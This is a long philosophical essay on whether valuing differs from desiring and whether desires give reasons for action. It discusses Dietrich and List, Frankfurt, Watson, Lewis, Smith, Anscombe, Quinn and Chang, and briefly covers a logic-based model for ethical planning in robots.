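Schwarz's other objections concern salience itself. Suppose you prefer coffee to tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theorist who said that only the colour of the cup was salient would predict your choice correctly, although the colour is not your reason. Offering both drinks in both colours at once would test the theorist's claim. If only colour were salient, Axiom 1 implies that you would be indifferent between coffee and tea in red cups, so if you prefer the coffee, something other than colour must be salient. Just swapping the cups would not settle the matter, because the theorist could say that red was salient before and blue is salient now. The model can therefore be used to rule out the wrong answer in this case, but only with more evidence than a single choice provides.

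The test doesn't show what makes a property salient. Dietrich and List treat salience as a basic notion and suggest that a property might motivate an agent when she can conceive of it, understands what it would be like, or pays attention to it. Schwarz suggests they could instead define the salient properties as the agent's reasons for her preferences. But then the theory could not also explain what reasons are, and it would be unclear why a change of attention should change the agent's reasons.

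Schwarz also argues that some reasons are not salient properties of the options. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but it will be raining whether or not you carry one. If the options are described fully enough to include everything you care about, one is staying dry with the slight awkwardness of carrying an umbrella, and the other is getting wet with your hands free. You prefer the first because you stay dry, and the rain doesn't add to that preference unless you also care about rain for its own sake.

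Dietrich and List could represent the rain if they described the options less fully. Since their weighing relation needn't be separable, an agent could rank {rain, umbrella} above {rain} but rank {umbrella} below having neither. This gives the right preferences, but it lists the agent's attitudes to umbrellas in different weather without explaining them. Schwarz offers a better diagnosis. He distinguishes reasons that specify what ultimately matters to the agent, such as being dry, from reasons that are facts making an option likely to deliver it, such as the rain, and he thinks Dietrich and List model only the first kind. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's argument scheme has a separate place for circumstances, so an agent can cite the rain to explain why carrying an umbrella promotes comfort.

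### Explaining a preference and justifying it

The car buyer can explain her preference for the Hybrid by saying that it is green and that she ranks green above fast. Dietrich and List don't claim that this justifies her preference. In their 2013 paper, they distinguish explaining a preference by motivating reasons from justifying it by normative reasons. They give the example of a policy maker who wants to invade an oil-producing country to secure cheap oil. The prospect of cheap oil explains the policy maker's preference, but they deny that it is a normative reason for the invasion.

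Replacing M with N, the set of normative reasons that apply to the agent, lets the same rule represent justification. The rule then yields the preferences she ought to have. For her actual preferences to be justified, her motivating reasons must be a right or permissible set of normative reasons, and her weighing relation must also be acceptable. Someone moved by the right considerations can therefore still have unjustified preferences. For example, the policy maker might care about both cheap oil and the deaths a war would cause, but give the deaths too little weight.

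They also call a preference justifiable if some permissible set of reasons and some acceptable weighing relation would produce it, whether or not they did so in this case. The corrupt minister's preference for the tax on sugary drinks is justifiable, since concern about childhood obesity could lead to it, but it isn't justified, because she holds it for the wrong reason.

The distinction depends on two ideas of rationality, which Dietrich and List associate with Hume and Kant. Formal rationality requires an agent's preferences to be consistent and her beliefs to respond properly to evidence. Substantive rationality also concerns the content of her preferences. Economists officially accept only the formal idea, but many also assume that people pursue their own interests, which Dietrich and List find ironic because this is a claim about the content of preferences.

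In Dietrich and List's example of a prisoner's dilemma, what a player should do depends on which payoffs are salient to her. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose each player ranks outcomes by adding up the payoffs that are salient to her. A player who attends only to her own payoff does better by not cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players' payoffs are salient to her, she should cooperate, because the total is then 4 instead of 3 when the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the other doesn't. The weighing relation is the same in both cases, and both sets of preferences are formally rational. A self-interest theory implies that only her own payoff is relevant, while a utilitarian theory implies that both are. Dietrich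 and List can state each theory in their framework, but they can't use the framework to show which is correct.

Dietrich and List think that people can deliberate about which properties ought to move them, and that this may resolve some disagreements. Other disagreements may remain, since Mary and Jane could agree that success and separation both matter but weigh them differently. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change a weighing relation, though they note that moral philosophers often argue about the relative importance of reasons.

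The weighing relation is also open to interpretation. It may represent the agent's judgements about which combinations of properties are better, which might be mistaken, or only her dispositions to prefer some combinations to others. The theorem holds on either interpretation. Dietrich and List describe a version in which the weighing relation is a stable, fundamental preference over options as the agent perceives them, and her changing preferences over actual options derive from it. A Humean could accept that version in full and take the fundamental preference as given.

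## Whether valuing something differs from wanting it

A Humean can treat the values in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model in the same way. When the agent in the bar says it wants lager because it values happiness, the Humean takes this to mean that the agent wants to be happy. The derivation then justifies one want by another, just as Hume's man explains his wish to exercise by his wish to stay healthy.

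One version of this objection is trivially true, because philosophers often use "desire" for anything that moves a person to act, and in that sense every value that moves someone is a desire. Watson uses "desire" this broadly in *Free Agency* (1975) and still argues that valuing differs from wanting. Philosophers disagree about whether the attitudes in this broad class are fundamentally one mental state or many (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

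A more serious version holds that values are desires of a special kind, either steadier than most or directed at other desires. To answer it, we need to find something a value can do to a desire that another desire can't. A wish to sleep late conflicts with a wish to catch the early train, and a person will act on one of them, but neither wish shows that anything is wrong with the other. If values are more than desires, they should be able to show that something is wrong with a desire, as well as compete with it.

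### Steady desires

Atkinson and Bench-Capon call values persistent, which suggests that a value might just be a desire that lasts. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, distinguish how strong a desire is from how stable it is. Someone may want to watch late-night films just as much as she wants to play the guitar regularly, but reflection would weaken only her desire for films. Sayre-McCord and Smith call stable desires "robust" and think they make up a person's distinctive personality.

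But they deny that a desire's robustness gives it any normative weight. A desire may last because a person has thought hard about it and found nothing against it, or because of an addiction or a childhood trauma. Changeable desires can also be a sign of good sense. A student might come home from college as a vegetarian socialist, then as a vegan communist, and later as a libertarian who eats meat, because people keep giving her good reasons to think again. If the guitar player's values are only her robust desires, then knowing them helps us predict that she will still want to play next year, but it doesn't show what is wrong with watching a film tonight.

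Watson's examples suggest that a desire can be steady without being a value. Someone whose upbringing taught her that divorce is always wrong may keep her aversion to it for life, even though she sees no justification for staying in her own marriage. She may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about considering it, but Watson thinks she doesn't value staying married, because her aversion comes from her upbringing rather than from what she now judges to be right.

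### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave some desires a special standing without appealing to judgements about what is good. His *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes three people with the same drug addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain from taking it, and he wants his desire to refrain to win, though it never does. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one wins. He can reason carefully about how to get the drug but never asks whether he wants this craving to move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade.

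A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some other desire. A "second-order volition", in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire that a particular desire should move one to act. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a physician who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but not want to act on it. An unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to refrain, so he does have a second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks that this volition makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own", so that the addict can reasonably say he takes the drug against his will.

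Frankfurt used second-order volitions to explain what makes someone a person with a free will. Sayre-McCord and Smith report that he later denied that they could explain valuing, but others have used them for that purpose. If valuing is having a second-order volition, the unwilling addict's value does more than compete with his craving, because he has sided against the craving by wanting it not to move him to act.

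Watson asks why it should matter which side the addict takes. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding one only increases the number of competing desires. The addict could be as indifferent to which of his second-order desires prevails as the wanton is to which of his first-order desires does. The same question would arise for third-order desires.

Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt holds that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so the man can properly refuse to consider whether he wants to want this. Watson replies that the refusal is arbitrary unless there is something special about commitment. If there is, the desire gets its authority from the commitment rather than from its higher order, and the man could have committed himself directly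 to his work without forming any desire about his desires.

Frankfurt also doesn't restrict what a second-order volition can be based on. He says in a note that people can form such volitions capriciously, and that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. The willing addict's volition therefore has the same standing as the unwilling addict's. If the unwilling addict's volition discredits his craving, the willing addict's volition would discredit any passing wish to give up the drug.

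Sayre-McCord and Smith describe the philosopher Michael Bratman as holding that a desire is a person's own if she has a policy of treating it as providing a reason. They ask whether she could have this policy while believing that the desire provides no reason. If she could, they doubt that the policy gives the desire any special standing. If she couldn't, having the policy seems to amount to judging that the desire provides a reason, and Bratman had hoped to do without such judgements.

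### Judging something worth pursuing

Watson thinks that judgements about how good things are distinguish valuing from wanting. He explains this by contrasting Hume with Plato. In terms of decision theory, Hume's view is that reason estimates how likely each outcome is and calculates the expected utility of each action, but doesn't determine how much the agent values the outcomes to begin with. The view Watson takes from Plato is that reason also judges how good the outcomes are, and that these judgements can themselves move people to act.

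Watson imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her crying child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing humiliatingly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Both want something they don't value. The mother sees nothing good in drowning her child, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

A Humean might say that these are only momentary urges that conflict with everything else the person wants. But Watson also describes a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and these desires may be as persistent as any. Watson contrasts him with a man who sees some value in sex but more in celibacy. Both abstain, but only the second man thinks he is giving up something good. Second-order desires don't clearly capture this difference, because both men might want to be rid of their sexual desires, the first because he thinks they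 are evil and the second because they make celibacy harder.

Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that he would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, define a "good, fulfilling, and defensible life". They belong to the person's valuational system, which combines with his factual beliefs to produce judgements about what he should do, all things considered. His motivational system consists of whatever moves him to act. The two systems overlap a great deal, since Watson thinks judging something good involves wanting it. They can still conflict, because appetites, emotions and habits from childhood also move people.

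On this account, people can use their values to criticise their desires. The squash player's judgement that there is nothing good about hurting his opponent is about the very thing he wants, so it is more than a competing urge. If the judgement is true, his desire has nothing to recommend it. He can criticise his values too, but only by relying on other values. Watson thinks nobody can step back from all of their values at once, because they would then have no standpoint from which to judge anything.

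Watson accepts that some values depend on desires. We value meals partly because food appeals to us when we are hungry, and most of us would think we had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced our hunger and our dinners. Similarly, the agent in the bar may value a cold drink only because it gets thirsty and enjoys relieving its thirst. Desires can also temporarily distort people's judgements. In the heat of the match, the squash player might think that his opponent deserves to be hit. Watson refers to a cool moment to exclude such judgements, though he admits that they make it harder to tell what a person values.

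Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects that calling an end defensible doesn't make it defensible. Someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon could sincerely describe a life of howling as good and fulfilling. Watson's account explains how this person could criticise his desire for an early night on the basis of his values, but not why anyone, including him, should trust those values. Watson could leave that unexplained because his aim was to show why we think of a kleptomaniac's thefts as unfree, but anyone who wants values to justify desires has to explain it.

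### Lewis on valuing and value

If valuing is a kind of judgement, it isn't obvious why it should move anyone to act. Smith, Lewis and Johnston discuss this problem in their symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Michael Smith begins with three claims: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it, and motivation requires a desire. Each claim is plausible, but if beliefs and desires are as separate as Hume thought, it is hard to see how all three could be true.

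David Lewis avoids the problem by treating valuing as a desire. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, not to believe that it is valuable. The unwilling addict desires the drug but doesn't desire to desire it, so he doesn't value it. Frankfurt's physician is a harder case, because he wants to desire the drug and yet doesn't seem to value it. Lewis could reply that the physician wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients, and that valuing something requires wanting the desire for its own sake.

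Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, also gives an account of what it is for something to be a value, in the sense of having worth. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, this means having the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which we get by imagining as vividly and thoroughly as we can what it would be like for it to be real.

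This means people can value the wrong things. Suppose Jane wants to desire fame. If she and the rest of us fully imagined being famous, we might all stop wanting to desire it. Jane would then value something that isn't a value. Frankfurt's account offers no comparable way for a second-order volition to be mistaken.

Lewis's test resembles Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy but applies to valuing rather than desiring. The squeamish diner who loses his appetite for tripe might still wish he liked it. His desire for tripe would fail Brandt's test, but his valuing of it could pass Lewis's. Hubin's objection to Brandt still seems to apply, because even if we would value something after imagining it fully, we can ask why we should value it now.

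Smith (1989) quotes Lewis as denying that it would help to count a disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality. Smith disagrees, and proposes that an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is at least somewhat desirable. Smith admits that there may be no valid principles of this kind. In that case, he thinks, all judgements that actions are right in this sense would be false, and we might have to revise our idea of rightness.

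Smith can also explain why judgements motivate people without treating the judgements as desires. He thinks it is irrational to believe that an action is desirable but have no desire to do it. A rational person who has the belief will therefore have the desire too, though an irrational person may not.

Smith has another argument against identifying valuing with desire. A person can be more or less certain that something is good, and can think it more or less important. Jane might be sure that a tidy house matters slightly, but doubt whether fame matters at all while thinking that, if it does, it matters enormously. Desires differ in strength and can change over time, but Smith doubts that this can represent both certainty and importance. Second-order desires might help, since the strength of the desire to desire something could represent certainty and the strength of the desired desire could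 represent importance. But then Jane must have a strong desire to have a weak desire for a tidy house, and it isn't clear why certainty about something trivial should produce a strong desire.

### Valuing without wanting

A person with depression can value something without wanting it. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, imagine a man named Barak who used to work hard at his relationship with Abby, shared her joys and disappointments, and gave special weight to her needs. He then becomes severely depressed and does almost none of these things. If asked, he still sincerely says that he values the relationship.

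Jahn and Beck distinguish two accounts of valuing, which differ on whether Barak, who is depressed, still values his relationship. On the surface account, valuing something is having enough of the dispositions to act, feel and deliberate that are characteristic of valuing it. Barak has lost too many of these dispositions, so on this account he no longer values the relationship. On the layer account, valuing something is having an underlying mental state that represents it as valuable and normally produces those dispositions. Barak may still have this state, with his depression preventing its usual effects.

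A defender of the surface account might argue that depression only masks Barak's dispositions, and that perhaps a drug could bring them all back. Jahn and Beck respond by distinguishing a disposition to give weight to Abby's needs from a disposition to do so when not depressed. Barak lacks the first, even if he has the second. They acknowledge that people can disagree about which dispositions valuing requires, and they don't use the case to decide between the two accounts.

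Barak presents a problem for anyone who thinks valuing is ordinary wanting, because he seems to value something he feels almost no inclination to pursue. Lewis can explain the case if Barak wishes he still cared about Abby's day. If Barak is too depressed even for that, Lewis must conclude that he no longer values the relationship. Watson holds that a person who was never inclined to act on a supposed value, even in appropriate circumstances, wouldn't really have it. But he could deny that severe depression is such a circumstance. Smith has the simplest explanation, which is that Barak may still believe the relationship is worth working at, but his depression prevents him from responding to that belief as a rational person would.

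Some people wholeheartedly do what they don't judge to be best. Someone might stay up playing cards every night while thinking that he should spend the time on something better, yet feel no conflict and have no wish to be different. Frankfurt can say that the desire to play is fully the man's own, since a second-order volition doesn't need to rest on any judgement about what is good. On Watson's account, the man acts against his values, even though nothing in him resists. Watson accepted in a 1987 paper that people sometimes act like this.

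The card player seems to stand behind his card-playing without judging it best. This makes it difficult to describe values as whatever an agent subscribes to. If subscribing to something means standing behind it, card-playing may be one of his values. If it means judging it worth pursuing, and he thinks the games are a waste of time, card-playing is not one of his values, and any desires he derives from it have a different kind of support.

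### Values and desires as rivals

Some designers of artificial agents treat values and desires as competing motives, without deriving one from the other. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a model for robots. Each value is a condition that a plan can satisfy, such as never harming anyone, and the designer assigns each value a priority level. The robot compares plans by the values they satisfy at the highest level, and considers a lower level only if the plans satisfy exactly the same values at every level above it.

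The robot also has desires. A number μ, which Grandi and colleagues call the robot's "degree of morality", sets their priority relative to its values. With m levels of values, μ can be any whole number from 1 to m + 1. The desires take level μ, and any values at that level or below move down one place.

Suppose that a hospital robot values not harming people above not leaving doors open, and wants to deliver blood on time. It has three possible degrees of morality:

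| μ | Highest priority | Middle priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivering on time | Not harming people | Not leaving doors open |
| 2 | Not harming people | Delivering on time | Not leaving doors open |
| 3 | Not harming people | Not leaving doors open | Delivering on time |

If the robot can deliver the blood on time only by leaving a door open, it will leave the door open unless μ is 3. If it can be on time only by knocking down a visitor, it will knock the visitor down when μ is 1. Grandi and colleagues suggest that designers should often limit the range of μ so that a robot's goals can't override its safety values.

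In this model, the robot uses its values to choose between plans, but it doesn't get any desires from them. A hospital porter might want to deliver blood because she cares about the patients who need it. The robot simply has that desire, and its values can only outrank it or be outranked by it. Watson also thinks values and desires can conflict, but he thinks values produce desires too. The mother's judgement that her child's life matters makes her want to keep the child safe.

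The model also makes it hard to say how a value differs from a desire. Grandi and colleagues write both in the same logical language, and their values can include conditions with no ethical content, such as keeping doors closed. Once the designer has set μ, the robot treats its desires as one more level of values. Closed doors count as a value and punctual deliveries as a desire only because the designer put them on different lists.

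### What a derivation from values can add

If values are only steady desires, deriving a desire from a value shows that someone wants one thing because she wants another, which she has probably wanted for some time. If values are second-order volitions, the derivation shows which of her desires she wants to act on. Neither fact gives her a reason for the desire she started from.

Lewis's account creates a further problem, because on his view an agent that values happiness desires to desire it. If the agent also believes that lager would make it happy, we can conclude at most that it wants to want lager, not that it wants lager. People usually do desire what they want to desire, and then we can derive a desire for lager, but only by relying on their ordinary desire for happiness. Barak lacks the ordinary desire for an evening with Abby. He might want to want one and know that booking a table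 would help, without having any desire to book a table.

If valuing is judging that something has worth, the derivation can start from a judgment instead of a desire. Smith accepts the principle that if an action is desirable and a person can do it by doing something else, that other thing is also desirable, at least as a means. The agent in the bar can therefore reason that becoming happier is worthwhile and that it can become happier by quenching its thirst, so quenching its thirst is worthwhile too. This reasoning supports a desire to quench its thirst if Smith is right that a rational agent wants what it believes to be desirable.

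In that case, the agent has both revealed that it wants happiness and claimed that happiness is worth having. Someone can dispute that claim in a way they can't dispute a mere report of what the agent wants. So the derivation justifies the desire only if the claim is true or the agent has good grounds for believing it. Othello's judgement that his honour is worth a life would have to meet the same condition.

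Atkinson and Bench-Capon's formal model fits any of these accounts. The set V contains happiness whether the agent judges happiness to be good, wants to desire it or has simply wanted it for years, and the same desires follow from the rules in each case. Answering the objection that values are only desires therefore requires an account of what the agent is doing when it values something, which the model doesn't provide.

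## Desires with nothing to be said for what is wanted

On Hubin's view, a desire can give a person a reason to act even when it doesn't come from any of her values and its object has no worth. Elizabeth Anscombe and Warren Quinn each described a strange want that seems to count against this view. Anscombe asked whether such a want makes sense, and Quinn asked whether it gives anyone a reason to act.

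### The saucer of mud

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. She thinks we can't make sense of this until he tells us what is desirable about having the mud. If he said that it feels pleasantly cool on his hands, nobody would need to ask why he wants that. Hume thought his exercising man could give no further answer after saying that sickness is painful, but on Anscombe's account "it's painful" is itself a good answer.

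According to *On Desiring the Desirable*, an article about this passage, Anscombe requires only that the man think the mud is good in some way. He can be wrong about whether the mud is good in that way, but it must really be a way of being good. He meets this requirement if he wants the mud because he thinks it will cure his rash, even if it won't. If he wants it because it is brown, he must also be able to say what is good about its being brown.

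Unusual tastes can pass the test too. Bruckner discusses people who want to count blades of grass, collect dryer lint or copy out *War and Peace* by hand. He argues that getting what they want makes their lives go better if and only if they can say what is desirable about it. His claim is about well-being, but it suggests that the problem with wanting the mud is that the person can't say what is desirable about it, not that mud is an odd thing to want.

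Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that much of the puzzle about a man who wants a saucer of mud is grammatical. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another on a river bank, and we know which because we know what people usually do with fish. People have no usual purpose for saucers of mud, so we don't know what the man is asking for. If he says he wants someone to hand him one, we understand him, which is why we think he is odd. We may still wonder why anyone would want this, but we would wonder the same about a passenger who wanted the most uncomfortable seat on a plane.

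Lenman is right that the man isn't talking nonsense. He also suggests that we count certain features as desirable because people steadily want things that have them, not the other way round. Anscombe rejected this idea, but Lenman finds nothing in her discussion that refutes it. In any case, a desire can make sense and still give no reason to act on it, as Othello's wish to kill Desdemona shows.

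### The radio man

In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), Quinn imagines that whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on, other things being equal. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and he has no further goal in turning radios on. His behaviour isn't a reflex either. As Smithies and Weiss point out in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, he will go into a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. This makes him a harder case for Humeans than Stampe's nervous tennis player.

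Quinn's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about, the radio man desires that radios be on.
2. If everyone has some reason to satisfy each of their ultimate desires, and the radio man has this desire, he has some reason to turn on radios.
3. He has no reason to turn on radios.
4. So either a desire is more than a disposition, or some ultimate desires give no reasons.

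Quinn didn't choose between these conclusions. He was sure that the man's state couldn't give him a reason, but he wasn't sure whether it was a desire. He then proposed that the missing element is the thought that turning on radios leads to something good or away from something bad. This proposal goes beyond the argument, because the man also lacks other things, including any enjoyment.

A Humean might reply that the man does have a reason, but it is too weak to bother mentioning. Quinn anticipated this by supposing that nothing counts against turning on the radio. Even a very weak reason should then make the act sensible, but Quinn could see nothing sensible about it.

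Smithies and Weiss try to support Quinn's verdict with the principle that a person has a reason to do something only if reflection makes it rational for her to believe that she has one. The radio man can tell by reflection that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't enjoy turning on radios and isn't helping anyone. He can discover his disposition only by observing what he does. Smithies and Weiss compare him to a "super-blindsighter", imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, who forms reliable beliefs about objects in a part of his visual field where he consciously sees nothing. Such a person seems to have no reason for those beliefs until he learns how reliable they are.

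But once the super-blindsighter learns this, he has a reason. A Humean could say that the radio man likewise discovers a reason when he notices his disposition. Smithies and Weiss reply that being disposed to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it. That is plausible, but the Humean denies it, so the argument still depends on our agreeing with Quinn about the case.

Lenman thinks it is a mistake to examine one desire in isolation. He describes a man who wants the radio on because he expects to enjoy the music. The man also wants pleasure in his life because he might regret a life without it, and because people tend not to like those who never have any fun. These desires support one another, which makes it harder to say that his choice involves no evaluation. Lenman concludes that reasons might come from rich and stable patterns of desire, even if a single disconnected desire gives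 none.

His example includes pleasure, which many people think is worth having whether or not it fits into a pattern. A fairer test would be a man who is disposed to turn on radios, buy batteries for them and avoid rooms without radios, but who gets nothing out of it. This man's dispositions fit together well, but he seems to have no more reason to turn on a radio than Quinn's man does.

### Seeing what one wants as good

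Anscombe and Quinn suggest that people ordinarily see something good in what they want. The guise of the good is the thesis that seeing something good in a thing is part of desiring it. This thesis contradicts Hume's premise that passions represent nothing, because it implies that a desire for lager represents lager as good in some way.

One objection is that people seem to want things they see no good in. Chang's *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* describes a teenager who wants to play truant because she believes she has no reason to. It also describes a diabetic attracted to a chocolate cake, although he knows that he dislikes chocolate and that a single bite would kill him. Small children and animals raise a different problem. A child can want mashed carrots before she has the concept of a reason, and a hungry dog presumably has no opinion about the worth of food.

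These objections are most damaging if seeing something as good means believing it is good. Alex Gregory holds that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, gives a counterexample in which Tom wants a slice of cake only because of its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters Tom so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure, and tells him so. Tom believes the scientist and now thinks that the coating counts against eating the cake, but he still wants some when he looks at it. Gregory dealt with a similar case by saying that a heroin addict has a compulsion and not a desire. Shaw answers that Gregory can't refuse to call Tom's inclination a desire just because it resists Tom's judgement.

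Perception is a better model for desire. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and the cake might similarly look good to Tom. But if wanting the cake requires that Tom seem to have a reason to eat it, he needs the concept of a reason, and so does a child who wants ice cream. Shaw finds this implausible, because the child's desire seems to make sense of her choice just as an adult's would. Some philosophers say instead that a desire presents its object favourably, without the thought that it is good. Shaw thinks they haven't explained what presenting it favourably means.

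Shaw's own explanation is that people have the mechanisms that produce their desires because those mechanisms moved their ancestors to eat, drink, flee and mate. When a shopper sees ripe strawberries and wants to eat them, her attention keeps returning to how red and plump they are, and she feels an impulse to give those features weight in deciding what to do. Shaw regards this as exercising a competence for responding to reasons, much as an archer exercises skill in shooting. An archer can shoot skilfully and still miss, and a desire can similarly lead someone to treat a feature as a reason when it isn't one. Having such desires doesn't require the concept of a reason, so children can have them too.

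This explains why acting on a desire can be rational from a person's own point of view, but it doesn't show that wanting the strawberries gives her a reason to eat them. Shaw deliberately leaves that open. Shaw also assumes that people have reasons to eat, drink and do the other things these mechanisms evolved to promote. The account is less convincing for a desire to visit Mars, which Shaw says it covers but which is only indirectly connected with survival.

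McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, begins with what desires allow people to know. On a long flight, Ruth's legs ache and she feels an intense desire to stretch them. She seems to know immediately that relief is a reason to stretch. A desire-based theory can easily explain how, because it holds that her desire makes it true that she has a reason. But then an ultimate desire could never be wrong about there being some reason to satisfy it. If Ruth's desire only represents stretching as good, it can be wrong, but it seems to entitle her only to judge that relief is *probably* a reason.

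McCormack distinguishes two kinds of desire to solve this. Some desires are awareness of a thing's worth, and these give knowledge and guarantee that there is a reason to pursue the thing. Others are illusions of worth, which a person is entitled to ignore. Ruth's desire is of the first kind, and a desire for mud would be of the second if there were nothing good about having the mud. However, this solution assumes that things have worth whether or not anyone wants them, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that.

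*Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* proposes that wanting something is simply lacking something one needs, and that what a thing needs depends on what it is to be a good thing of its kind. On this view, nobody could want a saucer of mud without needing one, which is hard to believe.

### Counting the same thing twice

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that even a desire for something worthwhile adds nothing to the reasons for pursuing it. Chang reconstructs his argument in two steps.

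The first concerns which desires can make an action rational. Raz distinguishes desires proper from urges, such as an urge to turn on radios. An urge just happens to a person, and Chang says it can no more make her action rational than a vending machine's internal state can make dispensing a can rational. A desire proper lasts only as long as the person believes that its object is good in some way, and therefore that she has a reason to pursue it. Chang adds that there must really be such reasons. Otherwise, a person could have a desire that nothing supported and, however rational she was, be unable to recognise this while she still had the desire.

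The second step is that counting the desire as another reason would count the same thing twice. Suppose the only thing to be said for a pint of lager is that it will relieve the agent's thirst, and the agent wants it for that reason. The lager then has one point in its favour, which the agent has noticed. Listing the desire alongside the relief would make it seem to have two.

This second step is convincing for any desire that rests on reasons. Smithies and Weiss think that some desires give reasons, but they accept the step for those that don't. If someone has good grounds for avoiding a colleague and wants to avoid him because of them, her desire adds nothing to those grounds. If her desire comes from paranoid beliefs, it gives her no reason at all. The same applies to desires that people derive from their values. The overtime worker wants a ninth hour because eight hours bring in too little.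 If an adequate income is worth having, that is a reason to work the extra hour, and wanting to work it adds no further reason.

Many desires don't seem to rest on reasons. Chang says she sometimes wants to turn a cartwheel on the pavement, or to order a dish because it is green. She doesn't have to believe she has a reason to do these things, and she isn't in the grip of an urge. Hawkins similarly thinks that desires, in the ordinary sense, are states we simply find ourselves with. If nothing else counts in favour of the cartwheel, Chang can treat her desire as a reason to do it without counting any consideration twice.

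### Feelings of attraction

Smithies and Weiss think the radio man lacks a feeling, not a belief. When someone wants something for its own sake, she feels attracted to it or averse to going without it, or would if she thought about it. A person who hates tomatoes can avoid them at a salad bar while deep in conversation, because the thought of eating them would disgust her. Such feelings present things in a good or bad light, and people can notice them by reflecting. Smithies and Weiss conclude, provisionally, that only these feelings and the dispositions to have them can give reasons without themselves needing reasons.

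Having a reason to pursue something doesn't seem to require believing that it is good. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't form beliefs about what is good. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but his sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help. Attraction doesn't require enjoyment either, since someone can look forward to a retirement that will bore her. Feeling compelled to do something isn't enough for attraction, because a person with an irresistible urge to vomit may see nothing attractive about vomiting.

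Smithies and Weiss argue that we ordinarily take desires to give reasons, so a state that merely moves someone isn't a desire. On this view, the radio man has no desire to turn on radios. *Whimsical Desires* adds that people can want things without being disposed to act, for example when they want the past to have been different. So a disposition to act may be neither sufficient nor necessary for a desire. But if desires give reasons by definition, we still need to know why feeling attracted to an action is a reason to do it.

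Smithies and Weiss answer that feeling positively about an action gives a person a reason to believe there is something good about it, and that this is enough to give her a reason to do it. They mean reasons relative to what a person knows. In this sense, they say, Williams's man has a good reason to drink from the glass of petrol as long as he has reason to think it is gin. They also say that the man in Davidson's example, who has a yen to drink a can of paint, has some reason to drink it, though the prospect of being sick is a much stronger reason not to.

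This makes attraction look like evidence of worth. A stick in water goes on looking bent after we learn it is straight, but its appearance then gives us no reason to think it is bent. Similarly, suppose the man in Davidson's example knows that there is nothing good about drinking paint, not even a moment's pleasure, but still feels the yen. The yen then seems to give him no reason to drink.

### "I feel like it"

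Chang agrees that attraction can give reasons, and she looks for cases where nothing else could. She adapts the famous example of Buridan's ass, which stands between two identical bales of hay. She supposes that the ass feels like eating the left bale, but not because of any feature of the bale. She thinks the ass then has more reason to go left, and that going right would be puzzling. Since the bales are identical, the ass could enjoy the left one more only because it feels like having that one, so the feeling isn't just a sign of extra enjoyment. The ass also needn't be frustrated if it gets the other bale, so its reason needn't be to avoid frustration.

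Raz made a similar concession. He thought that if a pear and a banana are equally acceptable and someone wants the banana, it is irrational for her to take the pear. Chang points out that Raz's own account of desire can't explain this, because the person doesn't believe she has more reason to take the banana. Scanlon and Parfit, who also deny that desires generally give reasons, allowed minor exceptions.

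Chang thinks these exceptions are part of something much more general. If someone feels like Chinese food, that counts in favour of having it, even if an Italian meal would be better in every other way. A person might have better reasons to become a doctor than a philosopher until she takes into account how strongly philosophy attracts her. But attraction isn't always relevant. For example, it shouldn't affect whether someone saves one drowning stranger or two.

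This leads Chang to a hybrid view, on which some reasons come from the fact that a person wants something and others from the worth of what she wants. Chang argues that both kinds have the same source, rather than one inside the person and one outside, because every reason is a fact about an action or its object. There may be nothing to be said for running away from a harmless cockroach as such, but if doing so calms a person's fear, Chang thinks that this counts in its favour. In the same way, it can count in favour of eating ice cream that it satisfies an attraction to it.

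Redescribing actions like this doesn't settle which desires give reasons. The radio man also satisfies a disposition when he turns on a radio, so Chang still has to explain why satisfying an attraction is different. Her example of the ass doesn't quite explain this. We would be puzzled if the ass felt like going left but went right. But we would be just as puzzled if the radio man walked past a silent radio, even though he has no reason to turn it on. Our surprise may only show that we expected the ass to do what it felt like doing. Her dinner example is more persuasive, though people usually also enjoy a meal more when they feel like having it.

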